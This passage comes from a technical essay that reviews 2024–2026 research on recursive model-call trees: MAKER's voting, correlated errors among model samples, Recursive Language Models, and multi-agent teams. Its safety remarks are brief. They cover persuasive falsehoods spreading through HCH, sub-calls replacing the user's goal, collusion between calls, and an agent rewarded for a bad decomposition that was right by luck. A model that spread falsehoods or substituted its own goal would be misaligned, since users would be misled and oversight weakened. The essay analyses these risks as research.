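MAKER is good evidence that redundancy can stop errors from accumulating, as the defenders of HCH claim. But Meyerson and colleagues supplied the decomposition themselves, because they wanted to test whether models could carry out a plan, not devise one. The experiment therefore doesn't address Wentworth's objection about finding good divisions. Meyerson and colleagues also concede that ordinary code can solve the puzzle. The harness runs the calls in a chain and no call starts another, so the setup is more like Ought's relay of programmers than like HCH.

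A preliminary experiment by the same team came closer because it was recursive and the model chose the decomposition. One model call splits a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the answers, other calls vote on the proposed splits, and the process repeats to a maximum depth of five. With enough voting, gpt-4.1-mini solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. However, people have known how to break multiplication into simpler problems for centuries.

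The second condition is that each step has one right answer. The procedure for the puzzle allows exactly one move at each position, so correct votes always agree. If instead 80% of responses were right but split evenly among ten wordings, and the other 20% contained the same mistake, each correct wording would get 8% of the votes and the mistake would win. *DIANOIA* (2026), which proposes a method for combining several model calls, reports this problem with computer programs. Voting among five samples raised accuracy by only 2.0 percentage points on a set of Python problems. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to recognize answers that mean the same thing, but that adds another step that can fail.

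The error rate also depends on where the votes are counted. MAKER counts all the votes on a move together, but a parent in a call tree may see only the winning answers from lower groups. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) analyses nine workers whose votes go either straight to a supervisor or through three team leads. If five workers are right and four are wrong, a direct count gives the right answer. But if two of the wrong votes fall in one team and two in another, two of the three leads report the wrong answer and the supervisor accepts it. With independent errors at a rate of 10%, using team leads raises the final error rate from 0.09% to 0.23%. The increase disappears if the leads pass their vote counts to the supervisor.

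### Shared weights and shared mistakes

The voting formula also requires errors to be nearly independent. In MAKER, all the votes on a move come from the same weights and the same prompt. The first vote is sampled with no randomness and the rest with very little. Random sampling varies the responses but does not remove the model's tendency to misread a particular prompt.

*Odds Law* (2026) gives the consequence as a theorem. Let S stand for everything the voters have in common on a question, and p(S) for the chance that one of them is right given S. As the number of voters grows,

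P(the majority is wrong) → P(p(S) < ½).

Adding votes removes random errors but not errors the samples share, so errors still compound over a long task. If the model is wrong more often than not on a fraction q of the steps, the probability of completing all s steps correctly is at most (1 − q)ˢ, even with unlimited voting. With one such step in 100,000, the chance of completing a million steps is at most about one in 22,000. A 95% chance would require fewer than one such step in about 20 million.

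Majority voting can still make long runs reliable when voters' errors are slightly correlated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models each vote with a normally distributed disturbance, a share ρ of which is common to all voters. If each voter is right with probability p, an infinitely large majority has an error rate of Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.99 and ρ = 0.2, the error rate is about one in 10 million, and a run of a million steps would be free of errors about 90% of the time. When ρ = 0.5, the error rate is one in 2,000, and a perfect run of that length is practically impossible.

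MAKER's records contain some shared errors. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues had gpt-4.1-mini answer the same 10,000 moves twice, and it got none wrong both times. But at one error in 1,000, each set would contain only about ten mistakes, too few to reveal a modest overlap. In the full run, if errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. The researchers found many more such moves when they counted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, and fewer when they discarded both kinds. Discarding these responses helped mainly by reducing shared errors, since they were too rare to affect the average error rate much.

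One move took 18 votes to decide. In the two published examples of wrong answers, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top disk, and moved disk 13 onto it. The two answers recorded the resulting position differently, so the harness counted them as different answers. Splitting the votes for the wrong move in this way may have helped the correct answer win.

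Errors overlap far more on questions that call for knowledge or judgment. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.906 between the errors of two answers from the same model on Fermi estimates, which are rough calculations of unfamiliar quantities. A set of n answers with an error correlation of ρ is equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), Claude predicted the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of voters, and five runs were no more accurate than one for the group Claude represented worst.

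Meyerson and colleagues propose rewording the prompt for each vote or using different models. Using different models helps only partly. In the Fermi study, their errors still had a correlation of 0.591, so by the same formula any number of answers is worth at most 1.7 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine model judges was worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

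Copies of one person would share blind spots too. Christiano's hope that a group can make chance lapses rarer and the voting formula both depend on copies lapsing independently. In the theorem's terms, what he calls an attack is a value of S for which p(S) is close to zero. Judging what the user really wants is also likely to be more like making a Fermi estimate than making a move in the Towers of Hanoi.

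Meyerson and colleagues suggest that tiny steps could make AI systems safer, since each call receives little information, can affect little and has less opportunity to collude with others. Their experiment could not test this, because every prompt contained the full procedure and each step had only one legal move, which left no room for a competing goal. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) cites MAKER in support of a theory in which checks between agents keep errors close to zero even in deep networks. It calls the match structural, because the theory uses deterministic checks and MAKER uses repeated random samples. Its basic model covers missing answers but excludes persuasive or confidently wrong messages, which Wentworth expects to spread through HCH.

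## Benchmark tests of models that call themselves

Unlike MAKER's developers, some researchers have let the model do much of the decomposition and scored the results on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. Much of the evidence is about one design, the Recursive Language Model, and it is mixed on whether deeper trees work better.

### Who chooses the split

In least-to-most prompting, an early method, a model breaks a problem into simpler sub-problems and then solves them in order, using earlier answers to solve later ones. It decomposes the problem only once, before solving anything, and follows examples that researchers put in the prompt. In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes and rates several possible next steps, and a search program decides which to pursue. The branches are alternative attempts at the same problem, so they do not form a call tree in the sense of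 HCH, where each branch does a different part of the work.

In ADaPT, the model first tries to carry out a task directly and writes a plan to divide it only if that fails. ReDel and THREAD let the model start sub-calls at any point. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) object in *Recursive Language Models* that ReDel and THREAD still cannot handle an input longer than the model's context. If the root call has to read the whole text before dividing it, the text must already fit in that context.

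### How a Recursive Language Model works

In a Recursive Language Model (RLM), the harness stores the text as a variable in a Python session instead of giving it to the root directly. Variables in the session persist from one piece of code to the next. The root receives the question, the length of the text and instructions for accessing the text. It then writes code, which the harness runs, and receives a shortened version of the printed output. This repeats until the root gives a final answer. Researchers also use "recursive" in a different sense, for neural networks that run data through the same layers several times.

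The code can also call a model. A few lines of code can cut a text into a thousand slices, send each slice to its own sub-call and store the replies in a list that the root never has to read. In most earlier harnesses, the root had to write out every request, which limited it to a few requests. An RLM can start a sub-call for every line of a text, or even every pair of lines. It can also return a variable as its answer, so the answer can be longer than the model could write in one context.

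Zhang and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5 had 1,000 documents, about 8.3 million tokens in all. The task was to find who won the beauty pageant in the thirteenth year of a town festival named after a vegetable stew, from a description that gave neither name. GPT-5 guessed that the stew might be dinengdeng, from the Philippines, and wrote code to search for that word and a few others. It sent one promising document to a sub-call, which returned a name, and used two more sub-calls to check the details. The answer was right, and the run cost about eight cents. Hardly any of the text reached a model, and the search worked because the root call already had the right words to search for.

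The stored text resembles the pointers in strong HCH, since a call can pass on text it has not read. But when GPT-5 was the root, Zhang and colleagues used the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls to save money, so the sub-calls were not copies of the root.

### Results at four depths

At depth 0, an RLM can run code but cannot call a model. At depth 1, its sub-calls are ordinary model calls. At depths 2 and 3, a sub-call can have its own Python session and start further calls. The depth is a limit, so a root allowed three levels can still use only one.

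Zhang and colleagues used four benchmarks. CodeQA has multiple-choice questions about large collections of code. BrowseComp-Plus has questions like the one about the festival, each with 1,000 documents. In OOLONG, the model gets thousands of trivia questions and has to determine, for example, whether more of them have a number or a place as their answer, which requires working out the type of each one. OOLONG-Pairs uses the same kind of data, but the model has to find every pair of users whose trivia questions meet some condition. Its F1 score falls for both missing pairs and wrong ones.

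| | No harness | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5** | | | | | |
| CodeQA | 24.0* | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0* | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| **Qwen3-Coder** | | | | | |
| CodeQA | 20.0* | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0* | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
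| OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

*Some or all inputs were too long for the model's context.

For GPT-5, depth helped most on OOLONG-Pairs, where the score rose at every level. This benchmark requires the most work for its length because the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. It is also the smallest, with 20 questions, and Zhang and colleagues built it themselves. On OOLONG, the first level of sub-calls added 20 points, but the next two levels together added only two points, the value of one task out of 50.

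When the answer lies in a few places in the text, most of the benefit came from keeping the text outside the context. With GPT-5 and the text in a file, the coding agent OpenCode scored 94.0% on BrowseComp-Plus and 64.0% on CodeQA, about as good as the best RLM. It scored 4.8% on OOLONG-Pairs.

Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, got worse on CodeQA with each added level. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors, which stop Python from running the code. Qwen3-Coder made many more of them than GPT-5, and sub-calls that also have to write code can fail in the same way. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers counted these errors only in depth-1 runs, so they did not observe them spreading to deeper levels. It also doesn't explain why the same model gained 23 points on BrowseComp-Plus between depths 1 and 2. Its average score over the four benchmarks fell only slightly,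 from 43.2 at depth 0 to 41.5 at depth 3. The prompts also differed, since those for depth 2 and deeper had to describe another kind of sub-call and when to use it.

Syntax errors also differ from the errors in the reliability formula because Python reports them, so the model can try again. Many of Qwen3-Coder's successful runs contained at least one syntax error. Python reports no error when a sub-call puts a question in the wrong category.

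A model can also fail when returning its answer, as Qwen3-Coder did in one run on OOLONG-Pairs, where it had to list pairs of users. It had sub-calls label the questions, then used code to build the full list of pairs and stored the list in a variable. The harness rejected its attempt to return the variable, and the model repeated the whole job five times, with new sub-calls each time. When the harness finally required an answer, the root wrote an incorrect one from its own context instead of using the stored list. On another benchmark, Qwen3-Coder misused the final-answer format in 16% of its turns.

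The same model would start thousands of sub-calls for a simple task on which GPT-5 used about ten, until the researchers added a warning to its prompt. GPT-5 also benefited from guidance, doing better on OOLONG when its prompt contained examples of decomposition, even from an unrelated task. Its first split also affected its final score, although it often recovered from a bad one. The benefit of examples qualifies Wentworth's claim that good divisions are scarce, since a few examples can teach a model to divide a task, at least when the same simple division works for the whole text.

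### When a model needs to be told how to divide

The tasks so far were hard mainly because the inputs were long. LongCoT-mini has short problems that need long reasoning, and their sub-problems depend on one another's answers. Zhang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on it with and without the RLM harness at depth 1, and with and without hints on how to decompose the problems.

| | Overall | Mathematics | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
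|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with hints | 28.6 | 37.0 | 27.0 | 32.0 | 19.1 | 30.0 |
| RLM | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| RLM with hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without hints, the harness raised the overall score by 12 points but lowered the scores in mathematics from 26.0% to 5.6% and in computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. The gains came largely from logic and chess, which probably suit a model that can write code.

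The hints restored performance in both subjects. Under them, the root must do no mathematics itself. One sub-call first lists the sub-problems and how they depend on each other, copying each question word for word. The root then sends out every sub-problem whose inputs are ready, along with the earlier results, unchanged. Before using an answer, the root must either check that the answer is plausible or have another call solve a reworded version of the problem and get the same answer.

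Defenders of HCH expect a designer to work out this kind of protocol once for every copy to follow. Here it worked far better than the model's own approach, but a person had to supply it. It also combines several measures, so the experiment does not show whether the planning, the exact copying or the checking made the difference. The tree may not have caused the improvement in mathematics, because GPT-5.2 scored 37.0% with an adapted version of the hints and no harness, five percentage points more than the RLM with hints.

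### A small test of depth 2

The first published RLM experiments used depth 1 by default. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated two of the benchmarks, OOLONG and S-NIAH, with other models and added depth 2. In S-NIAH, the model must find a number hidden in a long stretch of unrelated text.

| | No harness | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH, DeepSeek v3.2 | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
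| S-NIAH, Kimi K2 | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| OOLONG, DeepSeek v3.2 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| OOLONG, Kimi K2 | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Depth 2 scored lower than depth 1 in three of the four comparisons and the same in the other. Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models "overthink", starting redundant sub-calls and failing to follow the required format. The evidence for this is weak because each score comes from one run of 20 items, so the drop from 60.0% to 55.0% is a difference of one item. Even the largest drop, from 17 correct answers to 14, could easily be due to chance.

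Wang considers the effects large enough to trust without repeated runs, and cites DeepSeek's fall from 100% to 70%. That fall is harder to attribute to chance, because if both conditions were equally reliable, all six mistakes would occur in the same condition only about 2% of the time. But the fall is from no harness to depth 2, so it is better evidence against using an RLM for an easy search than against adding a second level of recursion.

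DeepSeek's score on OOLONG rose from 0.0% without the harness to 42.1% with it, but the true gain is unknown because the zero measures formatting. According to Wang's notes, the model had found the answers without the harness but wrapped them in long explanations, while the scoring program accepted only a short fixed form. At face value, the rise is the strongest result in favour of recursion, and Wang presents it as a gain in complex reasoning. Kimi K2, which had no such formatting trouble without the harness, lost more than 26 points with it. The texts in this test were at most half as long as those in the original OOLONG runs, so the model needed less help.

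Formatting also explains some of the harness's failures. In one depth-1 run, Kimi K2 returned a line of Python that would have printed its answer, but the benchmark required the answer itself. In a depth-2 run, DeepSeek was supposed to find the "special magic numbers" in a text, but it replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, the magic numbers of nuclear physics, which make an atomic nucleus unusually stable. Wang attributes this to deep recursion cutting the model off from the text, which would have left it with little except general knowledge. The question's vague wording may also have contributed, because it asked for the magic numbers "for unknown", apparently where a name should have been.

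DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds to answer an S-NIAH question without the harness, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Part of the delay comes from running sub-calls one after another, and Zhang and colleagues expect that running them in parallel would remove much of the delay.

Deeper recursion improved GPT-5's scores on most benchmarks, improved Qwen3-Coder's on one and lowered them on others, and improved neither of Wang's two models. The expressive-power theorems don't explain these differences, because they put every fixed depth from 1 upwards in the same class. The results probably differ because some models are more reliable than others at writing code, wording sub-questions and returning answers in the right form. Nobody had trained these four models to work as an RLM.

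### Training the root to delegate

*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026), by two of the RLM's three developers and a new co-author, returns to the question of training. It starts from the observation that models do badly on inputs unlike those they were trained on. A harness might avoid this problem by dividing an unfamiliar task so that each call sees a familiar kind of input. The paper describes such calls as "locally in-distribution". The idea resembles factored cognition, except that the pieces must be familiar as well as small.

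To test it, they trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on short tasks, rewarding runs that ended in a correct answer, and then evaluated it on versions of those tasks that were 2 to 64 times longer. For the RLM, they trained only on the root call's output, although the sub-calls ran on the same updated model. With the RLM, scores on the long tasks rose roughly in step with scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones.

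The figure of 64 comes from a task in which the model must find and reproduce particular passages in a text of up to four million tokens. Code alone can do this, and the RLM hardly ever made a sub-call on it. A harness with code but no sub-calls also transferred well. The result supports keeping the text outside the context, but it provides almost no evidence about recursion. On the tasks where the RLM did depend on sub-calls, the long versions were 4 times the training length for OOLONG-Pairs, 8 times for OOLONG and 16 times for Ada-LEval, which asks for the best of many answers to a question.

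Strategies also carried over between subjects. In one case, the model trained on ranking 300 tweets by how well they matched a description, such as tweets that accuse a Gulf monarchy of hedging. Its root learned to score each tweet from 1 to 10 with a separate sub-call and sort the results. The researchers then gave it 300 conversations with an AI system and asked for those in which the system claimed that a role it was playing was its real identity. The root wrote nearly the same program, and only the sub-calls had to deal with the new subject.

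Copying a strategy can also fail. Pi, a coding agent that the researchers trained for comparison, had to decide whether numbers were more common than descriptions among the answers to a list of trivia questions. It asked a sub-call to count each label with a simple text command. But the file did not label the questions, so the counts, 12 and 1, were meaningless. They happened to give the right answer, and the run received full reward. On a file eight times longer, the agent made the same two requests, got 12 and 1 again and gave the same answer, which was wrong. Training that rewards only the final answer can reinforce a bad division of the work when it produces the right answer by luck.

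### RLM-27B

Training on short tasks helped much less on a harder set of eight benchmarks, raising the average score of a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried to teach the root suitable strategies directly. For each benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 used separate examples to propose a program for dividing that kind of task, then created artificial tasks that the program would solve. Qwen3.8-27B attempted these tasks with the program as a hint, and the researchers trained it on about 8,000 of the successful root runs and a smaller number of sub-call runs.

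The resulting model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5, a relative gain of 27%. It made sub-calls in 97% of its runs, up from 43%, and needed about a third as many turns. Its score on BrowseComp-Plus stayed at about 65%, while its score on a set of questions about very long documents rose from 51.4% to 82.0%.

The strategy again came from outside the model that used it, in this case from a stronger model that knew the benchmarks. For three of the eight benchmarks, the training also replaced the sub-calls with stored correct answers, which reduced the compute needed. Training with answers that are always correct does little to teach the root model to check them, though the study did not test whether RLM-27B checks less than other models.

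Zhang and colleagues also tested recursion itself. They picked 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and joined them at random into sequences of four. The model had to solve each task to unlock the next and could try each one twice. If its successes were independent, it should have finished at least 0.975⁴, or about 90%, of the sequences. It finished 55.2%. Some of the gap may come from choosing tasks the model had already done well on, but the model also had to work through all four tasks in one growing context, which it had never been trained to do.

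A hint to use recursion lowered the share of sequences finished to 47.2%. The researchers then trained the model to solve one task and hand the rest to a new RLM with a fresh context, which raised the share to 77.5%. The same training lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B's share from 19.3% to 9.9%, so recursion helped only a model that could already solve the individual tasks.

This is some of the best evidence that isolated contexts can limit error compounding over a long job, but the conditions were favourable. The tasks were unrelated, so little information had to pass from one call to the next, and the harness showed whether each answer was right before the model could continue. The calls also formed a chain rather than a branching tree.

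### Are the sub-calls right?

A final answer can be correct even when the parts are wrong, as the meaningless counts showed. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked the RLM's sub-calls wherever they had correct answers for the sub-tasks. These are the scores after training, on the kind of task the model trained on and on the new one.

| What the sub-calls did | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
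| OOLONG: label a trivia question | 85.6 | 83.7 |
| OOLONG-Pairs: label a trivia question | 90.3 | 89.3 |
| Ada-LEval: judge a candidate answer | 93.4 | 83.0 |
| From trivia questions to spam: label a line | 85.9 | 87.3 |
| From tweets to AI conversations: score a document | 77.3 | 88.1 |
| From writing style to mathematics: score a document | 79.3 | 67.3 |

The first four rows show accuracy. The last two show the percentage of the time that a relevant document scored higher than an irrelevant one. The researchers cite OOLONG when they describe the sub-calls as similarly reliable on both kinds of task, and the table supports this for OOLONG but not in two other rows. Sub-calls did about 10 points worse on the longer Ada-LEval tasks and 12 points worse after the move from writing style to mathematics. They had scored 70.0 on mathematics before training, so the training slightly lowered their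 score. These gaps suggest that a familiar kind of input is not enough to make a call reliable.

The accuracies also show that a model can score points on these benchmarks despite many wrong labels. One of the long OOLONG-Pairs texts contains 787 trivia questions. If errors were independent, sub-calls with 89.3% accuracy would label all of them correctly about once in 10³⁹ attempts. The model can still get partial credit because a wrong label affects only some of the pairs. On OOLONG, opposite mistakes can cancel out when the question is which label is more common. Good scores here are therefore weak evidence that a tree keeps errors bounded.

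A check of this kind also does not test whether the sub-question was the right one to ask, so the bus call in the school trip example would have passed. These experiments also did not test whether a constraint set at the root reached the leaves, or how far a persuasive falsehood would spread. Most sub-calls labelled a line, scored a document or answered a self-contained question, so they had little opportunity to replace the user's goal with another.

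## When adding more model calls lowers accuracy

Voting among repeated answers, as in MAKER, raises accuracy on questions the model usually gets right and lowers it on questions the model usually gets wrong. Most tasks contain both kinds, so overall accuracy can rise and then fall as votes are added.

### Vote and Filter-Vote

*Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) studied two simple systems. Vote puts a question to a model K times and returns the most common answer. Filter-Vote also has the model look for problems in each answer and mark it correct or wrong. It then returns the most common answer among those marked correct, or among all the answers if none were.

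The researchers call a question easy if the system would settle on the right answer given unlimited calls, and hard if it would settle on a wrong one. A question is therefore hard for Vote when the model gives some wrong answer more often than the right one. The same is true for Filter-Vote, except that only answers that pass the filter count.

One hard question came from AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check. On a single call, the model gave the right answer 34% of the time and one particular wrong answer 56% of the time, so a vote over many calls would almost never pick the right answer. A filter that accepted 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would make the vote pick the right answer, which would then get more votes than the wrong one (0.34 × 0.9 = 0.31, against 0.56 × 0.4 = 0.22). If the filter accepted 60% of wrong answers instead, the wrong answer would still win.

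Chen and colleagues tested both systems with GPT-3.5 on AVeriTeC and on multiple-choice questions about physics, other sciences and common misconceptions. They collected 400 answers to each question and resampled them to simulate votes of different sizes. On AVeriTeC, the accuracy of both systems rose and then fell as the votes got larger. On 151 high-school physics questions, Vote's accuracy rose and then fell, while Filter-Vote's fell and then rose. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and different questions would be hard for a newer model. But the effect requires only some questions on which the most common answer is wrong, and the studies of shared errors found many such questions for recent models.

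### Why accuracy peaks

Suppose every question has two possible answers. Each model call is right with probability 0.85 on 60% of the questions and with probability 0.40 on the other 40%.

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.850 | 0.400 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.939 | 0.352 | 0.704 |
| 5 | 0.973 | 0.317 | 0.711 |
| 11 | 0.997 | 0.247 | 0.697 |
| Unlimited | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.600 |

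Five votes are best, and unlimited votes are worse than a single call. To see why, start with an odd number of votes, K = 2M − 1, and add two more. The result changes only if one answer was ahead by a single vote and both new votes go to the other. If C is the number of ways to choose M votes from 2M − 1, the right answer gains the lead with probability C·pᴹ⁺¹(1 − p)ᴹ and loses it with probability C·pᴹ(1 − p)ᴹ⁺¹. The net change in accuracy is

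C·[p(1 − p)]ᴹ·(2p − 1).

This is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Across all questions, the gain from the easy ones is proportional to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1275ᴹ and the loss from the hard ones to 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.24ᴹ. The gain is larger at first but shrinks faster, because the majority answer soon becomes almost certain on easy questions while it is still uncertain on hard ones. The loss first exceeds the gain at M = 3, when the number of votes rises from five to seven.

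In general, let α be the share of easy questions, p₁ the accuracy of one call on them, and p₂ the accuracy of one call on the hard ones. The gain shrinks faster than the loss when p₁ + p₂ > 1, meaning that p₁ is further from one half than p₂ is. The first two extra votes help if α is above

α* = p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − 2p₂) / [p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − 2p₂) + p₁(1 − p₁)(2p₁ − 1)],

which is about 0.35 in the example. Together these conditions determine the shape of the curve.

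| | α below α* | α above α* |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ + p₂ > 1 | Falls throughout | Rises, then falls |
| p₁ + p₂ < 1 | Falls, then rises | Rises throughout |

The paper's theorem assigns some of these conditions to different outcomes. Its proof assumes that p₁(1 − p₁) is larger than p₂(1 − p₂) when p₁ + p₂ > 1, but it is actually smaller. The paper's simulations agree with the table above. In the example, their accuracy peaks at five calls, while the printed theorem implies that accuracy keeps rising as calls are added.

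The best number of votes is sensitive to these probabilities. If each call had a 65% chance of answering an easy question correctly, instead of 85%, the optimum would be about 30. Chen and colleagues can estimate the optimum from a small sample of questions, but only if the answers are known. Their estimates matched the simulated optimum in all 15 settings they tried.

### When a checker can recognize the right answer

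Adding calls lowers accuracy on hard questions when the system chooses an answer by vote, but not when a perfect checker chooses it. In the example, a checker that picked a correct answer whenever at least one of the five was correct would raise accuracy from 0.711 to 0.969. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, which increases with N even when p is small.

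*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, on real tasks with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. These figures are for old models, but the weaker model beat the stronger system with many attempts because the benchmark's tests could identify a working fix.

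More attempts helped much less without automatic tests to identify correct answers. On a set of mathematics problems, a small Llama model produced at least one correct answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then selected one answer per problem, either by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement in accuracy from any of their methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%. These methods often missed the correct answer, partly because it was rare among the attempts on many problems.

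Even in programming, the tests were imperfect. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, running the tests twice on the same program could give different results. Brown and colleagues could also check 122 problems from a set of contest problems, and for 35 of them the tests rejected at least one supposedly correct solution.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Tests and model judges also accept wrong answers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) identified these false positives as the limit on repeated sampling, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for their effect. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and a checker accepts a right answer with probability τ and a wrong one with probability f. The system generates N answers and submits one of the accepted answers at random. Each answer is both right and accepted with probability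 a = τp, and accepted at all with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). The chance of submitting a right answer is the chance that the checker accepts something, multiplied by the chance that an accepted answer is right:

S = [1 − (1 − s)ᴺ] × a/s.

As N grows, the first factor approaches 1 and S approaches a/s. Under this rule, more attempts do not lower S, but they cannot raise it above a/s.

A checker has to be more accurate on questions that the model rarely gets right. For example, if a checker accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, accuracy can't exceed 75% on a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, however many attempts it makes. On a question that it gets right 1% of the time, the limit is about 4%, even though 500 attempts would almost certainly include a right answer. To raise that limit to 50%, the checker would have to accept fewer than one in 100 wrong answers.

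One remedy is to ask several judges about each answer. Iyengar tested this with published verdicts from eight model judges on two sets of questions. On GPQA, a set of science questions written by experts, a majority of nine judge calls accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than a single call did. With 64 candidate answers per question, this raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. On the mathematics problems of MATH-500, the extra calls changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points, because the judges made the same mistakes. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges.

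Taking a majority vote among judges amplifies whichever verdict they give more often. The vote lowers the ceiling when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. In the pooled MATH-500 data, the factors were 1.052 for wrong answers and 1.026 for right ones. When the ceiling was calculated separately for each problem, using nine judge calls lowered it on 61% of problems but barely changed the average.

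Checking can also lower accuracy when there are too few attempts to choose from. In a test on another software benchmark, the system made only one attempt at each bug. Using a model to filter the fixes cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the model rejected some working fixes and the system had nothing else to submit.

The problem remains with better models. In data on 17 models, a fixed set of programming tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. A stronger model probably makes subtler mistakes, which the same tests miss. For reward models, Iyengar found that the difference disappeared after adjusting the passing score for each model, but pass-or-fail tests have no score to adjust. A tree of capable copies may therefore need a better checker than a tree of weak ones.

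### One agent against many

In a call tree, extra calls can also work on different parts of a task or exchange messages about it. Such a system usually uses far more computation than a single call, so a fair test has to give one agent a comparable amount.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a single agent (a model that acts repeatedly with tools) with four kinds of team. The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks and gave every arrangement the same tools and prompts. The single agent got more rounds to make up for having no teammates. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In centralized teams, an orchestrator handed out work and combined the results, much like a root call with one level of sub-calls. In decentralized teams, the agents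 debated each other. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and also let agents talk directly.

The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with two of the teams.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
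| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can study company filings while another reads the news and a third examines operations, and the orchestrator needs only their findings. The Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. In a centralized team, the orchestrator still divided this task, assigning the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another. Only the third agent did necessary work. This supports Wentworth's view that some problems have no useful division.

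Kim and colleagues also report that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than they suggest. Decentralized teams outperformed a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time, and centralized teams did badly on command-line tasks, where it succeeded 34.4% of the time. The statistical term for the threshold also loses significance when the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks.

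Kim and colleagues report error amplification factors of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralized, compared with 1.0 for a single agent. They estimated these factors from the text of each run as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The factors do not count wrong answers, and the ratio of failed tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3. They also did not significantly predict performance once the analysis included other measures of coordination. Their order is still plausible, since an orchestrator can catch some mistakes before they reach the final answer. In centralized teams, 8.3% of errors or runs (the paper does not make the unit clear) involved forgetting earlier information, compared with 24.1% in independent teams.

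The budgets may not have been equal either. Kim and colleagues say they matched the reasoning tokens, but centralized teams averaged 27.7 turns to a single agent's 7.2, and elsewhere they describe the teams as using 1.6 to 6.2 times the token budget. Extra computation could explain part of the gain in finance. It makes the losses in Minecraft more convincing, because the teams did worse even with more computation. The bug-fixing and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per model and team.

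### Counting the extra computation

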